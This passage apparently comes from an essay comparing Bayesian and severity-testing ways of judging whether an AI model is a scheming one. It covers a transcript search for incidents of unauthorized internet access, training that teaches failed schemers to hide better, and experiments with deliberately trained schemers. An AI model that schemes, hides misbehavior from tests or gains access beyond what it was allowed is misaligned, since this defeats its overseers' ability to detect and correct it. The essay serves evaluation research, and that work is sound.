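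After its first search missed some of the transcripts with internet access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of such access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. A method that missed half of all incidents would find all four only one time in 16, if its misses were independent. Finding all four is therefore moderately good evidence that the search worked for incidents of this kind, but much weaker evidence about misbehavior that looks different or that Claude would fail to recognize in its own transcripts.

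Both readers should want to know whether developers trained the model to pass the test. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one, a model that passes the strong test still has a 2.3% chance of being a schemer. If they instead keep training each failed model until it passes, and this makes half of the failed schemers honest but teaches the rest to hide better, 6% of the models that pass are schemers. Ngo's preference for advance predictions addresses this problem, since a test no longer serves as a prediction once developers have trained against it.

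The severity reader can't avoid difficult estimates, though. The chance that a schemer would fail is 1 minus the pass rate the Bayesian needs, and neither reader has a collection of naturally occurring schemers to measure it on. A company must also decide whether to release a model whose safety nobody has tested well. Severity doesn't settle that decision, but the Bayesian has a method for weighing the possible harm against the benefits.

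### What research each reader would support

Both readers would value experiments in which researchers deliberately train schemers and see how many an independent team catches. If the team caught 16 out of 20, that would suggest that about 20% of schemers pass, although with so few models the true rate could be twice as high. Schemers built for an experiment may also be easier to catch than those that arise by accident. Both readers would also support tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work, and outside reviewers with enough access to run their own tests.

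A Bayesian would also fund work that changes the prior. If evidence lowered the prior from 10% to 1%, the credence after the weak test would be about 0.95%, which is lower than the credence after the strong test with a 10% prior. Measuring whether schemers have a higher learning coefficient than honest models could therefore be worth more than another round of ordinary safety tests. A severity reader would discount such work until it produced a prediction that could fail, such as which of several training runs would produce a schemer. This reader would give very little weight to counting arguments and expert surveys.

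Someone persuaded by Ngo would put more effort into theories of how training shapes a model's goals, even theories known to be partly false. The idea that assistants are characters is a good candidate. Its strict Bayesian form fits some of the evidence poorly, but the looser form has helped researchers find features inside models that control misbehavior. The same person would expect less from a guardrail whose guarantee holds only if the true theory is on its list. The engineers could still give the guardrail to a hostile team and count the harmful actions it lets through.
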